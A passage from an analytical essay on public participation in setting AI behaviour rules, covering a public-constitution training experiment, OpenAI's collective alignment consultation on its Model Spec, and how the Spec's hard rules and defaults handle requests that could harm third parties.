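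A model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's in all nine categories tested, and the two did about equally well in mathematics and language. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its principles. They published the votes and their calculations, so anyone who thinks the cut-off was wrong can try another. But participants could not change the cut-off, and the researchers remained responsible for what they removed.

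### OpenAI's consultation and its rules on harm

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation on the Model Spec, the document in which the company sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people from 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States, and all of them had to be able to read English. Each participant ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 requests selected by OpenAI and explained the rankings, rather than commenting on the Spec itself. A model then ranked the same responses according to its interpretation of the Spec. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time, and most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

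Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. It adopted some, postponed others, and set others aside "based on principle or feasibility". The reviewers considered safety policy, the company's product plans and risks that participants had not been asked about. For instance, someone who likes a single political message may not have thought about what happens when a system sends tailored messages to millions of people. People had also judged erotica without considering children's safety or users' emotional reliance on the model.

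These are good reasons to doubt that the rankings show what people would want on reflection, and they resemble Harsanyi's correction for missing information. But OpenAI did not ask participants whether the missing considerations changed their minds, nor did it check the final proposals with them, as it acknowledged. It also wrote that changes to rules higher in the Spec were less likely to succeed, so the public had the least influence over the rules that OpenAI treats as most authoritative.

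OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the Model Spec deals with requests that harm others. Users and developers cannot override its hard rules, which forbid behaviour that could contribute to catastrophes or direct physical harm, break the law, or undermine the order of priority among instructions. It makes no difference how strongly a user wants help making a bomb. Defaults rank below these rules and apply unless somebody asks for something else. For example, the model should not be abusive by default, but a user can ask it to make fun of him.

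An OpenAI model should carry out a user's wish unless a rule with more authority forbids it. This isn't a form of aggregation, because the model doesn't weigh the wish against those of the people it affects. OpenAI wants to benefit humanity but doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own, because OpenAI would then have to decide moral questions for everyone. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking him to justify the business. Tobacco will probably harm far more people than the crowd in the square would, but selling it is legal.

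The older constitution in Anthropic's experiment was broader, with an instruction to avoid encouraging activity that was "illegal, unethical or immoral". This wording covers cruelty that is legal, but leaves the model to decide what is immoral. OpenAI's hard rules are easier to predict, partly because they rely on the law, but this means they will share the law's faults. In a country where employers may legally make low-born staff use the back door, a ban on helping people break the law wouldn't stop a model from drafting X's house rules.

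A user who asks for jokes about himself is also waiving a protection that belongs to him, as Gibbard thought people should be able to do. The leaving speech would instead mock the colleague, who isn't part of the conversation and has waived nothing. Applying the default properly depends on identifying whom it protects.

According to OpenAI, anyone at the company can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version, taking public feedback into account. OpenAI balances three goals, one of which is to maintain its "license to operate", so the company's interests help to shape the rules. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that whoever sets the weights and floors in their method has great power over others, and they leave open who that should be. A German driver who dislikes the ban on distinguishing by age can vote for a party that would repeal it, whereas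 the colleague with the stammer can complain to OpenAI but has no vote on the Spec.
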